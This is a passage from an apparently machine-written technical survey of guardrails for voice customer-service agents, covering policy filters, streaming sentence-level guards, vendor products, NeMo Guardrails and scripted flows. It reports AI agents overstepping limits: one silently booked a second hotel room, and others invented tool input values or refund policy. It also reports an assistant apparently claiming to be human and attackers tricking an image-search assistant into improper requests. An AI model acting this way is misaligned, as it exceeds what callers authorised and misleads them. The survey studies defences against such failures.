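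Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether filters of this kind apply the rules they are given. When they shuffled the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.65% to 74.23%. They then took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in just 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a filter, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

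The second result is more worrying for a business. Suppose the shoe shop forbids its agent to offer discounts, then deletes that rule for a January sale. A filter that has learned what violations usually look like may keep blocking the discounts. The main attraction of these filters is that a company can change them by editing a document, but in testing the edits often didn't take effect.

Written reasoning helps but is slow. Qwen3-4B took 8.4 seconds on average when it reasoned in words, about twice the longest wait that callers tolerate. Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) is designed to keep the benefit without the delay. A larger model first writes out its reasoning for each training example, covering what the user really wants and which rules apply. LPG learns to do the equivalent in ten internal steps, each a list of numbers rather than words, and then writes only a short verdict such as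 "unsafe, policy 3". During training, its internal state when it gives the verdict has to match that of a model reasoning in words. Leaving out this requirement lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. The training examples also came with newly drawn and shuffled lists of rules, so that memorising the rules' positions would not help.

LPG took 748 milliseconds on average. On GuardSet-X, the test used for the shuffling experiment, it was right 96.85% of the time, 15 points ahead of DynaGuard-8B, but LPG had trained on other examples from GuardSet-X and DynaGuard had not. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG led in accuracy by only 72.19% to 71.82%. On the original DynaBench, the smaller DynaGuard-4B had the better F1, 69.94% to 61.25%, and on a test that neither had trained on, their scores were almost equal. The evidence that LPG solves the problem of speed is convincing.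 The evidence that it applies rules more faithfully is weaker, because Li and colleagues don't give its separate score on the deleted-rule test.

Later filters are faster or more accurate, though their scores come from different tests and aren't comparable. *Jev-Guard* (2026) picks the relevant branch of a company's policy and then judges the case against it, which takes 240 milliseconds in total. *AdaGuard* (2026) scored 88.2 on its own test of changing policies, higher than every dedicated filter it was compared with but slightly below Gemma-4-26B, a much larger general model that scored 88.8. A company that can afford to run a larger model may therefore not need a specialised filter. *SafePyramid* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which the filter must name every rule a conversation breaks. Knowing which rules were broken is useful to an agent because it should respond differently to a threat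 than to a question about a competitor's products.

If such a check runs once, on a finished reply, it takes 240 or 748 milliseconds, which fits within the second or so that a typical voice agent can spare. Checking a reply while the caller is already hearing it is harder.

### Missed abuse and false blocks

Serious abuse from a customer-service agent is rare, so even a good filter is usually wrong when it blocks a reply. Suppose an agent speaks 100,000 replies, of which 100 are abusive, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 abusive replies and 999 acceptable ones, so about nine in ten blocks are mistakes. If the errors fall at random, a call with ten replies has almost a 10% chance of including a wrongly blocked one.

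That may still be acceptable when the filter checks the agent's own words, because a slur in a recording of the call could do lasting damage. If the filter blocks a reply, the agent can say a plain, pre-approved sentence instead, and the caller loses a second or two.

Checks on the caller's words should have a much higher threshold, because customers with legitimate complaints swear too. When Vader leaves a rude player, the player loses some entertainment, but a refund line that hung up on a rude customer would deny her her money. Speech recognition could also wrongly transcribe a polite caller's words as an insult, and may do so more often for some accents than others.

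QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026) summarises a November 2026 talk by Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng on the support assistant's defences. Ordinary code first strips out disguised spellings and encodings. Classifiers then check the user's message for harmful content and attempts at manipulation, and the assistant's draft for harmful content. The system also keeps track of repeat offenders instead of judging each message alone. It deletes blocked messages from the conversation history, because the model would otherwise read them again at every later turn and might still follow them. The same protection could have helped Epic's character, which players wore down over several exchanges.

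Before letting a filter block anything, Airbnb runs it in shadow mode, where it classifies real messages without acting on the results. One such run showed that a configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages. The summary gives no error rates, so we can't tell how often the final configuration blocks legitimate messages or misses ones it should block. The method suits phone lines well because a company can run a new filter silently on a week of calls and have people listen to everything it would have stopped.

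Airbnb can start responding to a new attack without waiting to retrain a model. It first uses a blocklist of text patterns, then writes new instructions for a language model that acts as a filter, and later adds a trained classifier. Epic's hotfix may have been a blocklist. Even a quick fix needs testing on past conversations, because a blocked slur may also be someone's surname.

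## Live moderation systems: checking a reply while it is being spoken

A streaming check examines a reply while the model is writing it or the caller is hearing it. The developer has to decide how much text to collect before each check and whether the agent should stay silent until the check is done.

### Whole replies, sentences and tokens

Suppose the agent tells the customer with the late boots, "You have 60 days to send them back. After day 30 we give store credit instead of a refund." The two sentences are correct together, so a check on the whole reply would pass them, but the caller would hear nothing until both the model and the check had finished. Checking after each sentence lets the agent start speaking sooner. However, the check then evaluates the first sentence without the second and might block it for implying that a refund is still possible.

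A check after each token (a word or piece of a word) can react fastest, but it has almost nothing to judge when the reply has only reached "You have 60". *FreoStream* (2026) identifies this lack of later words as a general weakness of token-by-token guards.

Even matching exact phrases is harder when text arrives in pieces. "Full re" may come in one chunk and "fund" in the next, so a filter that searches each chunk separately misses the phrase. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a matcher that carries unfinished matches from one chunk to the next and decides whether to block before releasing each chunk. It blocks once two chosen patterns have both appeared, which for a shop might be "guarantee" and "refund". In about 200,000 test cases, it always made the same decision as a program that rescanned the entire text. It can still block too early when a chunk ends partway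 through a word, for example if "cat" is forbidden and the next letter would have made it "cats". Frost doesn't claim that it catches paraphrases, so it suits a short list of forbidden phrases, and another check has to judge meaning.

### How much time speech leaves for checking

A language model usually writes much faster than an agent can speak. Suppose the model writes 80 tokens a second, the agent speaks 150 words a minute, and a reply has four sentences of 15 words (about 20 tokens) each. A check takes 0.3 seconds, and speech synthesis needs another 0.2 seconds to start. The model then writes each sentence in 0.25 seconds, and the agent takes six seconds to say it.

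With no check, the caller hears the first word after 0.45 seconds. Holding back the first sentence until it passes a check raises the wait to 0.75 seconds, and holding back the whole reply raises it to 1.5 seconds.

Checks on the later sentences add no delay because they finish before the first sentence stops playing at 6.75 seconds. Even if the software runs the checks one after another, it approves the second sentence at 0.85 seconds and the fourth at 1.45, when the caller has heard only 0.7 seconds of the first.

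A slow check therefore matters mainly at the start of a reply. The Latent Policy Guardrail filter, which takes about 0.75 seconds, would finish checking each later sentence before it was due to be spoken. A developer could fill even the first wait with a pre-approved opening such as "Thanks, let me look at that", which takes about two seconds to say. Without such an opening, checking sentence by sentence doesn't shorten the wait for a one-sentence reply.

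The agent could also start speaking without waiting for the verdict. In this example, the first word would play at 0.45 seconds and the verdict would arrive at 0.55 seconds. If the verdict were to block the reply, the caller would hear a tenth of a second of it, plus whatever played before the audio stopped.

### SentGuard: a verdict after each sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, built a guard that works at sentence boundaries. It collects the model's output until punctuation marks the end of a sentence, then judges everything written so far together with the user's question. It blocks if

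p(unsafe | question, reply so far) ≥ η

where p is the guard's estimated probability that the reply is unsafe and η is a threshold. Otherwise it releases the sentence. Meanwhile the model is already writing the next one.

The training data, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 full and partial conversations covering eight categories of harm. Yu and colleagues generated potentially harmful questions and collected both safe and unsafe answers from language models, then added conversations from a public dataset, Aegis 2.0. They cut the answers off after different sentences, most often near the point where harm first appeared. Each fragment is labeled safe, uncertain or unsafe.

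They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on complete answers and afterwards on a mix of complete answers and fragments. On WildGuardTest, adding the fragments raised the share of unsafe replies flagged by the first sentence from 54% to 83%.

The comparison covered five dedicated guard models, including LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and two general models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average across five tests, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. When every guard could read the complete reply, SentGuard's average F1 was 88.7%, almost the same as the best competitor's 88.5%, so its advantage is that it flags unsafe replies earlier.

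Guards trained on complete replies can perform very badly on partial ones. On the StreamSafe test, LlamaGuard3 wrongly flagged 59% of safe replies and WildGuard 45%. That test includes the models' written reasoning, which a caller wouldn't hear and which may be unusually hard to judge. Even so, a filter's published accuracy may not hold when it checks a reply sentence by sentence.

SentGuard checks a reply in short chunks while the model is still writing it. Yu and colleagues tested it by replaying replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds on average. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds per reply. Running each check while the model wrote the next chunk added only 36 milliseconds, at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. This is fast enough for a phone line, but SentGuard checks for general harms such as violence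 and wouldn't detect a wrong refund deadline.

### StreamGuard: forecasting where a reply will lead

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) introduced StreamGuard, which tries to act before the harmful words appear. The paper gives the example of the opening "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet, but most of its likely endings would.

To create the training targets, Kavumba and colleagues took partial replies to unsafe requests and had four language models write four continuations of each. An existing guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored all 16 completed replies from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The target for the partial reply was the average:

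risk = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

If four of the sixteen endings score 1 and the rest score 0, the risk is 0.25. StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the partial reply alone, so it doesn't have to generate any endings during a conversation. The guards tested took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. In the experiments, a reply counted as blocked after two unsafe predictions in a row, which filters out isolated errors. The benefit is probably limited, because two neighbouring predictions are based on almost the same text and are likely to be wrong together.

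The main baseline was Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point where a reply has already become unsafe. On 813 unsafe replies, the largest StreamGuard model intervened by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9% entirely. Qwen3Guard-Stream did so in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly blocked about 4.5% of harmless replies that shared much of their wording with harmful ones. The first sentence was already unsafe in 91% of the unsafe replies, so the test is a poor guide to performance on conversations that become unsafe later.

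Using the highest of the 16 scores as the target, instead of the average, raised on-time interventions to 95.1% and wrong blocks to 6.8%.

It is unclear whether StreamGuard or SentGuard is more accurate, because neither paper tested the other's guard. Their results are also hard to compare. Both papers used Qwen3Guard-Stream as a baseline, but on closely related tests it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless replies in one paper and 4.6% in the other.

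Forecasting seems less useful for a phone agent built as a cascade than for text chat. Suppose the model has written, "You're past the 30 days, but I'll". It may go on to offer store credit, which is allowed, or a refund, which isn't. A forecaster has to guess which, but a guard that checks whole sentences can wait a fraction of a second and read the ending before the caller hears any of it.

### What developers can buy or build

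ElevenLabs sells a set of checks called Guardrails 2.0. A developer writes a rule in ordinary language, and a small language model checks each of the agent's replies against it. LiveKit has published a design in which a second model monitors the call in the background. OpenAI's kit for realtime agents runs developer-written checks on a transcript of the agent's speech.

| Design | What the check reads | Can the caller hear the words before the verdict? | What follows a violation |
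|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails 2.0, streaming mode | The agent's reply | Yes, often less than half a second | The call ends |
| Guardrails 2.0, blocking mode | The agent's reply | No | The call ends, or the agent tries again and can correct itself or transfer the caller |
| LiveKit's background observer | The caller's words | Yes, the agent's whole reply | A note changes what the agent does on its next turn |
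| OpenAI's output guardrail | A transcript of the agent's speech | Sometimes | The kit cuts the reply off |

In streaming mode, an ElevenLabs agent may start speaking before the verdict, according to the company's documentation, *Guardrails*. Often less than 500 milliseconds of audio gets out, roughly one word, which is enough for a slur but too short for a false promise about a refund. The company's product page, *Guardrails 2.0*, however, advertises checks on every response "before it reaches the user".

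In streaming mode, the only available response to a violation is to end the call. Blocking mode waits for the verdict, which typically adds 200 to 500 milliseconds of delay. It also allows up to three retries, in which the developer's instructions can tell the agent to avoid the violation, apologise and decline, or transfer the caller to a person.

ElevenLabs recommends streaming mode for voice and warns that blocking mode can be less predictable, especially with retries. That advice is questionable for a customer-service line. A typical turn has about a second to spare, so most callers could tolerate the wait for a check. Repeated retries add more delay because each one needs a new reply and a new check. With the earlier illustrative figures, three retries would take 3.9 seconds. A developer could avoid most of that delay by transferring the caller to a person in place of the first retry.

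The documentation dates from the product's alpha stage. Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026) records that the guardrails left alpha on 19 October, when ElevenLabs also added alerts for unusual numbers of guardrail triggers. A sudden rise could mean that callers are attacking the agent or that someone has written a bad rule.

*How to build a background observer for voice AI guardrails* (Parmelee, 2026) explains LiveKit's design using the example of a ride-share company's support line. After each caller turn, the observer sends the caller's last ten turns to a more capable model than the one holding the conversation. That model looks for danger, threats, fraud, and reports of discrimination or harassment. If it finds one, the observer adds a note to the agent's instructions. For a caller in danger, the instruction is to alert the safety team and keep the caller on the line. For suspected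 fraud, it is to carry on normally and not accuse anyone.

The observer never delays the conversation, but the agent may give a caller in danger one ordinary reply before reacting to the danger. The observer also doesn't monitor the agent's own replies, which Parmelee considers unnecessary. That is a serious gap for a company worried about invented policy. The same observer could read both sides of the conversation, and if the agent wrongly promised a refund, the observer could send it a note to say on its next turn, "I'm sorry, I made a mistake about the refund." The caller would at least hear the correction during the call, whereas Moffatt waited about three months for Air Canada to admit its chatbot's error.

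The output guardrail in OpenAI's kit runs by default after every 100 characters of transcript, and again at the end. OpenAI says the kit can often cut off a bad reply before the caller hears it, because speaking takes longer than producing the transcript. A hundred characters is about 17 words, which take about seven seconds to speak at 150 words a minute, but a model writing 80 tokens a second would produce them in about 0.3 seconds. When a guardrail triggers, the kit sends an event to the developer's software so the developer can decide what happens next.

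According to OpenAI's *Guide*, the Python version has no built-in guardrails for the caller's input in realtime sessions. Developers using OpenAI's system can instead turn off automatic replies and check the caller's words before requesting a response. In a LiveKit demonstration by WebRTC.ventures, a company that builds voice systems, a small classifier checks each of the caller's completed turns, and the language model receives only a version with sensitive details removed.

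Google Cloud also offers a choice between speed and strictness. Its "supervisor agents", which monitor whether another agent uses its tools properly and keeps good audio quality, can run in blocking or non-blocking mode.

### How false blocks add up

A small error rate per sentence becomes a large one over a whole call. If a guard wrongly blocks a share p of acceptable sentences and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in n sentences is

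1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the guard wrongly blocks 0.5% of sentences (p) and a call has 60 sentences (n), the chance of at least one wrong block in the call is 26%. A company that took 10,000 such calls a day would wrongly interrupt about 2,600 of them. If every block ended the call, as in ElevenLabs' streaming mode, all of those callers would be cut off. If the agent rephrased the sentence instead, many would notice only a pause. To bring the chance down to 1% per call, the guard would have to wrongly block no more than about one sentence in 6,000.

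SentGuard's 7.41% is a rate per reply, so it shouldn't be used in this formula as a rate per sentence. At that rate, ten safe replies would have a 54% chance of at least one false block. Ordinary talk about boots should cause far fewer false blocks than the safety tests did, but a developer would have to measure the rate on real calls.

Real errors aren't independent either. If a guard wrongly flags a standard sentence about refunds, it may block that sentence on every call that needs it. It may also block the agent each time it reads back a surname that resembles a slur, while most customers never have a problem. For a given average error rate, this clustering usually means that fewer calls are affected, but the same people are affected repeatedly.

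Checking a sentence again while the agent is still speaking the previous one can also reduce false blocks. In the earlier example, the fast check finished with the second sentence almost six seconds before the agent needed to say it. If the fast check flags that sentence, the software has time to run a larger model on it too. The agent would then have to change course only if both models flagged the sentence, and the caller wouldn't hear any extra silence. There is no spare time before the first sentence, which is another reason to open with approved words.

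### When the model produces speech directly

A text check on a speech-to-speech model can use only the transcript that accompanies the audio. OpenAI's guardrails work well when that transcript runs ahead of playback. If the transcript only kept pace with the speech, the caller would hear about seven seconds of the reply before the first 100-character check. Checking more often would help, though each check would then be based on fewer words. Forecasting would be more valuable here than in a cascade, because the caller would already have heard the sentence by the time it could be checked in full.

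A product's name doesn't show which situation applies. ElevenLabs' new Eleven Realtime models look like a single model to the developer, but Releasebot's notes describe separate settings for the language model, speech recognition and speech synthesis.

SentGuard reads only text, so it misses tone even when the transcript arrives on time. Yu and colleagues leave audio for future work, partly because harm conveyed by voice can build up continuously, without clear sentence boundaries.

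Some researchers now classify the sound of speech directly. *Beyond Content* introduced ToxiAlert, a model trained on 32,561 English clips, 6,728 of which are toxic only because of how the speaker sounds. One part of the model predicts whether the words, the delivery or both are toxic, and another predicts the type of harm. ToxiAlert recognised toxic delivery with an F1 score of 83.3%, compared with 19.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.3% for GPT-4o Audio.

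That gap probably overstates how well ToxiAlert would work on a phone line. It was trained on clips from the same collection as the test, while the two general models were not. About 39% of the collection is synthetic speech, generated in the voices of characters chosen to sound unpleasant. ToxiAlert also did slightly better than GPT-4o Audio on an outside dataset (72.3% balanced accuracy against 69.2%), but the labels in that dataset depend only on the words, so ToxiAlert's ability to judge tone outside its own collection remains untested.

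*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines a sound classifier with a transcript check and is designed to cover both the caller's audio and the agent's. The two run at the same time, and rules combine their scores, so that a child's voice and sexual content together can trigger a block. AudioGuard averaged 87.1% accuracy across its tests, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3. It took 1.4 seconds per sample, which would use up most or all of the spare time in a typical phone turn if the agent waited for it. Its sound classifier looks for sounds such as children's voices, imitations of celebrities and gunshots, so it wouldn't detect a sarcastic tone in the agent's voice.

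General audio models can't yet reliably detect sarcasm. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) found that adding audio to a transcript improved average scores by 1.0 to 6.8 percentage points, but the models raised more false alarms in exchange for missing some sarcasm less often. Given only the melody and rhythm of the speech, one model labelled almost nothing as sarcastic. *CLASH* (2026) altered the words and the delivery separately, and found that Qwen3-Omni distinguished sarcastic from sincere clips better when the original words were kept than when the original delivery was. A developer who uses such a model to check an agent's tone may mostly be checking the words a second time.

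## NeMo Guardrails and other ways of scripting a conversation

A filter checks words that a model has already produced, while a dialogue flow lays out the conversation in advance as steps and permitted moves between them. An agent can't, for example, reach the refund step until the caller has passed the identity check. Phone menus have worked this way for decades. The newer idea is to have a language model work out what the caller means while the flow keeps the procedure fixed.

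### How NeMo Guardrails chooses a reply

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA that runs between the user and the language model. Developers write its conversation flows in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, presented the toolkit as a compromise between older scripted tools and a language model on its own. The older tools assigned each message to one of a fixed set of intents and picked the reply from a fixed list, which gave companies tight control but made the bots rigid and hard to write and update. A language model alone is flexible but easily wanders off the subject.

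According to NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, the toolkit handles each message in three steps, the first of which is to work out the intent. The developer has listed example sentences under short labels, so "Can you pick up my return?" might appear under "ask for collection". The toolkit finds the five examples closest in meaning to the new message, puts them in a prompt and has the model write a label. The model can write a label that no developer defined, which the older tools cannot do.

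Next, the toolkit looks for a flow that matches the label. If it finds one, the flow determines the next step, which may be a reply or an action such as looking up an order. If it finds none, the model chooses the next step.

Finally, if the developer has written a message for the agent to say at this step, the toolkit uses it word for word. Otherwise, the model composes one.

The control is therefore only as complete as the set of flows. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel system with a flow for booking bus tickets. If a user asks for a flight instead, the model should generate a similar flow. This is convenient for a travel site, but if a shop has a flow for refunds and none for exchanges, its agent could make up an exchange policy. A cautious developer would add a catch-all flow that sends such requests to a person. By contrast, Colang 2.0, a newer version of the language,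 passes unexpected remarks to the model only if the developer switches on a feature called "llm continuation". In an example from NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails*, a flow written for "hi" and "hello" responds to nothing else until this feature is on.

The toolkit can also match a message to the wrong intent. Rebedea and colleagues tested this on 231 banking questions covering 77 intents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the right label 77% of the time when given all the available examples, but only 50% with one example per intent. The newer gpt-3.5-turbo scored only 38%, partly because it often generated labels of its own, and rose to 73% when the toolkit accepted labels with a similar meaning. Those models are obsolete, and current ones should do better. But when a match does fail, the agent follows the procedure for the wrong intent. If a caller says her boots never arrived and the toolkit labels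 this "ask for collection", the agent will try to arrange a collection for boots she doesn't have.

NeMo Guardrails also makes up to three model calls in sequence, which in 2023 roughly tripled the delay and cost of a reply. In NVIDIA's current examples, a greeting that has both a flow and a fixed reply needs one call and takes 0.48 seconds. A general question that has neither needs three calls and takes 1.79 seconds, including about 1.3 seconds to choose the label and the next step. That would use up most or all of the spare time in a typical phone turn. NVIDIA offers a setting that combines the three calls into one.

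NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list 0.24.1 as the latest version of NeMo Guardrails. Colang 1.0 is still the default, according to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*, although it mainly supports text and can't run several flows at once. Colang 2.0 can run several flows at once but remains in beta.

The toolkit now also has two engines, which NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* compares. LLMRails runs dialogue flows. IORails, which NVIDIA built for speed, checks inputs, outputs and tool calls but can't run dialogue flows, so the toolkit falls back to LLMRails for any configuration that includes a flow. A voice developer might reasonably use NeMo Guardrails for the fast checks and script the conversation in something else.

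### One flow and two callers

Imagine that the shoe shop will collect returned boots from a customer's home for $8. The customer whose boots arrived 38 days ago has accepted store credit and asks for a collection. In plain pseudocode, the flow might look like this:

```
flow: book a collection

  1. VERIFY
     ask for the order number and email address
     if both match one order        -> go to 2
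     if three attempts have failed  -> transfer to a person

  2. QUOTE
     fee = look up the collection fee for this order
     say exactly "Collecting your parcel costs {fee}."
     when the whole sentence has played -> go to 3

  3. CONSENT
     say exactly "Shall I book that for {fee}?"
     if yes            -> save consent to {fee} for this order, go to 4
     if no             -> explain how to post the parcel, end
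     if anything else  -> deal with it, then go back to 2

  4. ACT
     require a verified order and saved consent
     book_collection(order, fee)
     say the date that the booking software returned
```

A cooperative caller gives her order number, D4150, and her email address, and the shop's software finds the order. The agent quotes the $8 fee and asks whether to go ahead. She says, "Yes, please." The model labels this as agreement, the software saves her consent, and the agent books the collection and reads out the date. The model only has to understand her and perhaps phrase the request for her details, and it doesn't choose the fee or the sequence of steps.

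Another caller hears the price and, instead of answering, asks whether the shop opens on Saturdays. The model labels this as a question about opening hours, so the collection flow pauses while the agent answers. She replies, "OK, great." If the flow had still been waiting for a yes, it would have taken her reply as agreement to the $8 fee and charged her. The freight-negotiation agents that took a murmured "ok" as a deal made much the same mistake. This flow returns to the quote after any digression, so the agent repeats the fee and the question before it accepts an answer, which adds a few seconds to the call.

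She might also say, "Actually, make it the other pair, order D4162." The shop hasn't verified that order, the fee may differ, and any consent would apply to the wrong parcel. The software has to clear the verification, fee and consent, then return to the first step. The pseudocode above handles this badly because "deal with it" doesn't specify how to do that, which is the hardest part of the design. Campbell describes a feature of LiveKit's framework that can help somewhat, by running tasks in order but letting a caller go back to correct an earlier answer.

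An agent can also repeat a flow it has already finished. Campbell reports that after completing a hotel booking, a model sometimes re-entered the booking task on its own, filled in every field from the transcript and silently booked a second room. LiveKit's demonstration agent blocks this with a check in code that rejects a new booking if the caller hasn't spoken since the last one.

### From fixed wording to one long prompt

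NeMo Guardrails lets developers choose how much of a conversation to script. Other products give them less choice about how much to leave to the model.

In the strictest approach, the company writes every sentence and the model, if there is one, only picks among them. A lawyer can approve the whole script in advance, but a caller whose question isn't in it gets no useful answer.

Rasa, which makes software for building assistants, loosens this slightly in its CALM system. The model translates the caller's words into internal commands, such as one that starts a particular flow, and the flow determines every step after that. Rasa's *Thinking CALMly* advises developers to write branches, such as a different rule for minors, as explicit conditions rather than have the model choose between them. It also recommends hiding a flow from customers who aren't entitled to it. The shoe shop could hide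 its refund flow for any order delivered more than 30 days ago, and a caller who talked the model into a refund would still not get one. Rasa objects to freer designs because, as Nichol explains in *Beyond LLM Hype*, the agent works out the business logic afresh in every conversation. He thinks this might one day produce a good personal concierge, but he can't imagine a worse design for a business application.

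A state machine gives the model more freedom. It is a program that is always in one of several named steps and moves between them only by set rules. The model talks freely within a step but has only that step's instructions and tools. In Pipecat Flows, an add-on to the Pipecat framework, each step has a short prompt and a few functions, and calling a function moves the conversation to the next step. The idea is that a model with one small task and few tools has fewer things to mix up.

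LiveKit's tasks follow the same principle. In Campbell's example, a task that asks for permission to record the call has two tools, one for yes and one for no, and it can't finish without using one of them. Campbell advises passing only the spoken conversation from one task to the next. If the record of earlier tool calls is included, smaller models imitate it and invent tools with similar names. Hiding tools can also trap a caller, such as one who can't pass verification and wants to ask about something else. The hotel agent therefore has a tool that abandons the identity check and restores its full set of tools.

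Agent Script, Salesforce's language for its Agentforce agents, combines written instructions for the model with if-then conditions that the software evaluates. A developer can write a refund rule as conditions and leave the rest of the conversation to the model. Salesforce argues that business rules need to give the same result every time, while conversation benefits from flexibility.

The loosest approach is to put the whole policy into one long prompt and give the model all the tools. Google's "playbooks" are close to this. Google Cloud's *Generative versus deterministic* says they take less time to create and maintain, and allow kinds of conversation that companies couldn't offer before. Google also sells flows for developers who want more control.

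| Design | What determines the next step | Where the words come from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | The script | The company | A recorded phone menu |
| Model interprets, flow decides | The flow | Mostly the company | Rasa CALM |
| State machine | The model within a step, code between steps | The model | Pipecat Flows, LiveKit's tasks |
| Mixed script | Code for some rules, the model for others | Either | Agent Script |
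| One long prompt | The model | The model | Google's playbooks |

The case for leaving the model free is stronger than Nichol allows. A flow covers only what its author foresaw, but callers ask for two things at once, change their minds and describe problems that fit no category. In the simulated bank that Shi and colleagues used to test agents, some tasks depended on handling two requests in the right order. Nobody could write a flow for every such combination, but a model with the relevant rules can at least attempt to handle one. Developers also have to rewrite and retest each flow when the policy changes.

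An unscripted model's mistakes, however, are hard to predict. In *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026) used other models to attack an assistant that finds satellite images. Safety instructions in the prompt made the assistant more robust, but the attackers still occasionally got it to send improper requests to the image service. A separate guard built with NeMo Guardrails intercepted every attack in the test.

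For the shoe shop, it seems sensible to script the few procedures that move money or change an account, and to let the model respond freely elsewhere, such as when a customer asks about boot sizes and there is no procedure to follow.

### Testing the state machine against the long prompt

In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs directly. (IVR, or interactive voice response, is the technical name for a phone menu.) Their benchmark, JourneyBench, covers online shopping, loan applications and telecoms. A language model drafted ten company procedures as charts of steps linked by conditions. In the loan procedure, the next step depends on whether the risk level is "acceptable" or "high". Five contact-centre workers reviewed each chart, and only four of the ten were approved by all five. The benchmark uses three of those four.

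Balaji and colleagues then traced every possible path through each chart and turned the paths into 703 text conversations. GPT-4o played the customer, and the tools returned prepared answers. Everything worked in some conversations, but in others the customer lacked a necessary detail or a tool failed, and the agent was supposed to stop before any step that depended on that detail or tool.

One agent had the entire procedure in a single prompt, with the branches written as if-then statements and every tool available. The other was a state machine. After each tool call, ordinary code used the result to select the next step and replaced the model's prompt and tools with those for that step. Balaji and colleagues left out agents that write a plan before acting because they considered such agents too slow for live customer support.

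The scoring is strict:

score = correct input values ÷ expected input values, if the agent made exactly the expected tool calls in the expected order

score = 0 otherwise

If a loan application needs three tool calls with five input values between them, one wrong value gives a score of 0.8. Skipping the risk assessment gives zero, even if the final loan decision is right. The table shows average scores, with the long prompt first and the state machine second.

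| Model | Everything works | A tool fails | A detail is missing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 | 0.564 → 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 | 0.437 → 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 | 0.253 → 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 | 0.252 → 0.330 |

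For the two OpenAI models, the state machine made no difference when everything worked and helped only when something went wrong. The agent with the long prompt often carried on after a failed tool call or without a required detail, while the state machine more often stopped. Balaji and colleagues stress that GPT-4o-mini in a state machine beat the larger GPT-4o with a long prompt overall, by 0.649 to 0.564. In conversations without problems, however, GPT-4o with the long prompt led by 0.871 to 0.718. The benchmark deliberately includes many failures, so a company whose tools rarely fail can expect a smaller gain. But missing details may be common on phone calls, because voice agents often mishear email addresses.

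The best agent scored only 0.530 when a detail was missing. Code controlled the moves between steps, but within a step the model could still call a tool with a value the customer never gave. Some agents copied example values from the tool descriptions. One changed a customer's credit score from 720 to 700 because 700 was the example. The state machine was less prone to this, and a developer could reduce it further by removing realistic examples from the descriptions.

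The test favours the state machine because the simulated customer was told to go through the planned steps in order, and the charts contain no backward moves. The customer never asked about Saturday opening hours or switched to a different order, which is where a free model ought to do best. The score covers only tool calls, so an agent that quoted the wrong fee aloud and then made the correct booking would get full marks.

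All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle failed tools much better when working from a long prompt. Balaji and colleagues also work for Observe.AI, which already runs the winning design on more than 6,000 calls a day for its clients. They consider it straightforward to extend the design from text to voice by adding speech recognition and synthesis. That is optimistic, because if speech recognition gets an order number wrong, the state machine will still move to the next step. Still, their finding that code is better than a prompt at making an agent stop is plausible, and the differences when tools fail are too large to dismiss for three of the four models.

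### Olive's mother

In February 2026, people who phoned the supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its assistant, Olive, had begun talking about its family. eNCA's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* quotes a caller who gave a date of birth and then heard that Olive's mother was born in the same year. Olive told another caller that its uncle was one of the first fuel cells, which might be where Olive got its energy, and then asked for the caller's postcode, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026).

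Woolworths said the birthday responses, which sound like a language model making things up, were "written for Olive by a team member several years ago" to help it connect with customers. The company had recently removed them because of customer feedback. It added that Olive dated from 2018 and that many customers had praised its personality. Wilson reports in *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother* that the company attributed the remarks to intentional scripting and said Olive used pre-programmed scripts for some responses.

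The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1393* (2026) instead records that the behaviour reportedly followed an upgrade to Google's Gemini. That entry rests on a single news report, and Mediaweek wrote at the time that the upgraded Olive had not yet launched. The uncle line also reads as if a person wrote it, since the joke fits any caller born in the right year and leads neatly back to the next question. Uri Gal of the University of Sydney thinks a birthdate probably triggered a "fun fact" stored in an old decision tree. Genesys, which supplied Woolworths' phone system, says Woolworths connected it to Google's Dialogflow, one of the older intent-matching tools that Rebedea and colleagues describe.

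The script is therefore the best explanation for the birthday remarks, but it may not explain everything Olive reportedly said. One person wrote on X that Olive had "kept claiming to be a real person" to their mother and had described its own mother's angry voice. Woolworths mentioned only birthdays in its statement. The caller may have inferred the claim from Olive's talk of relatives, or Olive may have said something that no employee wrote.

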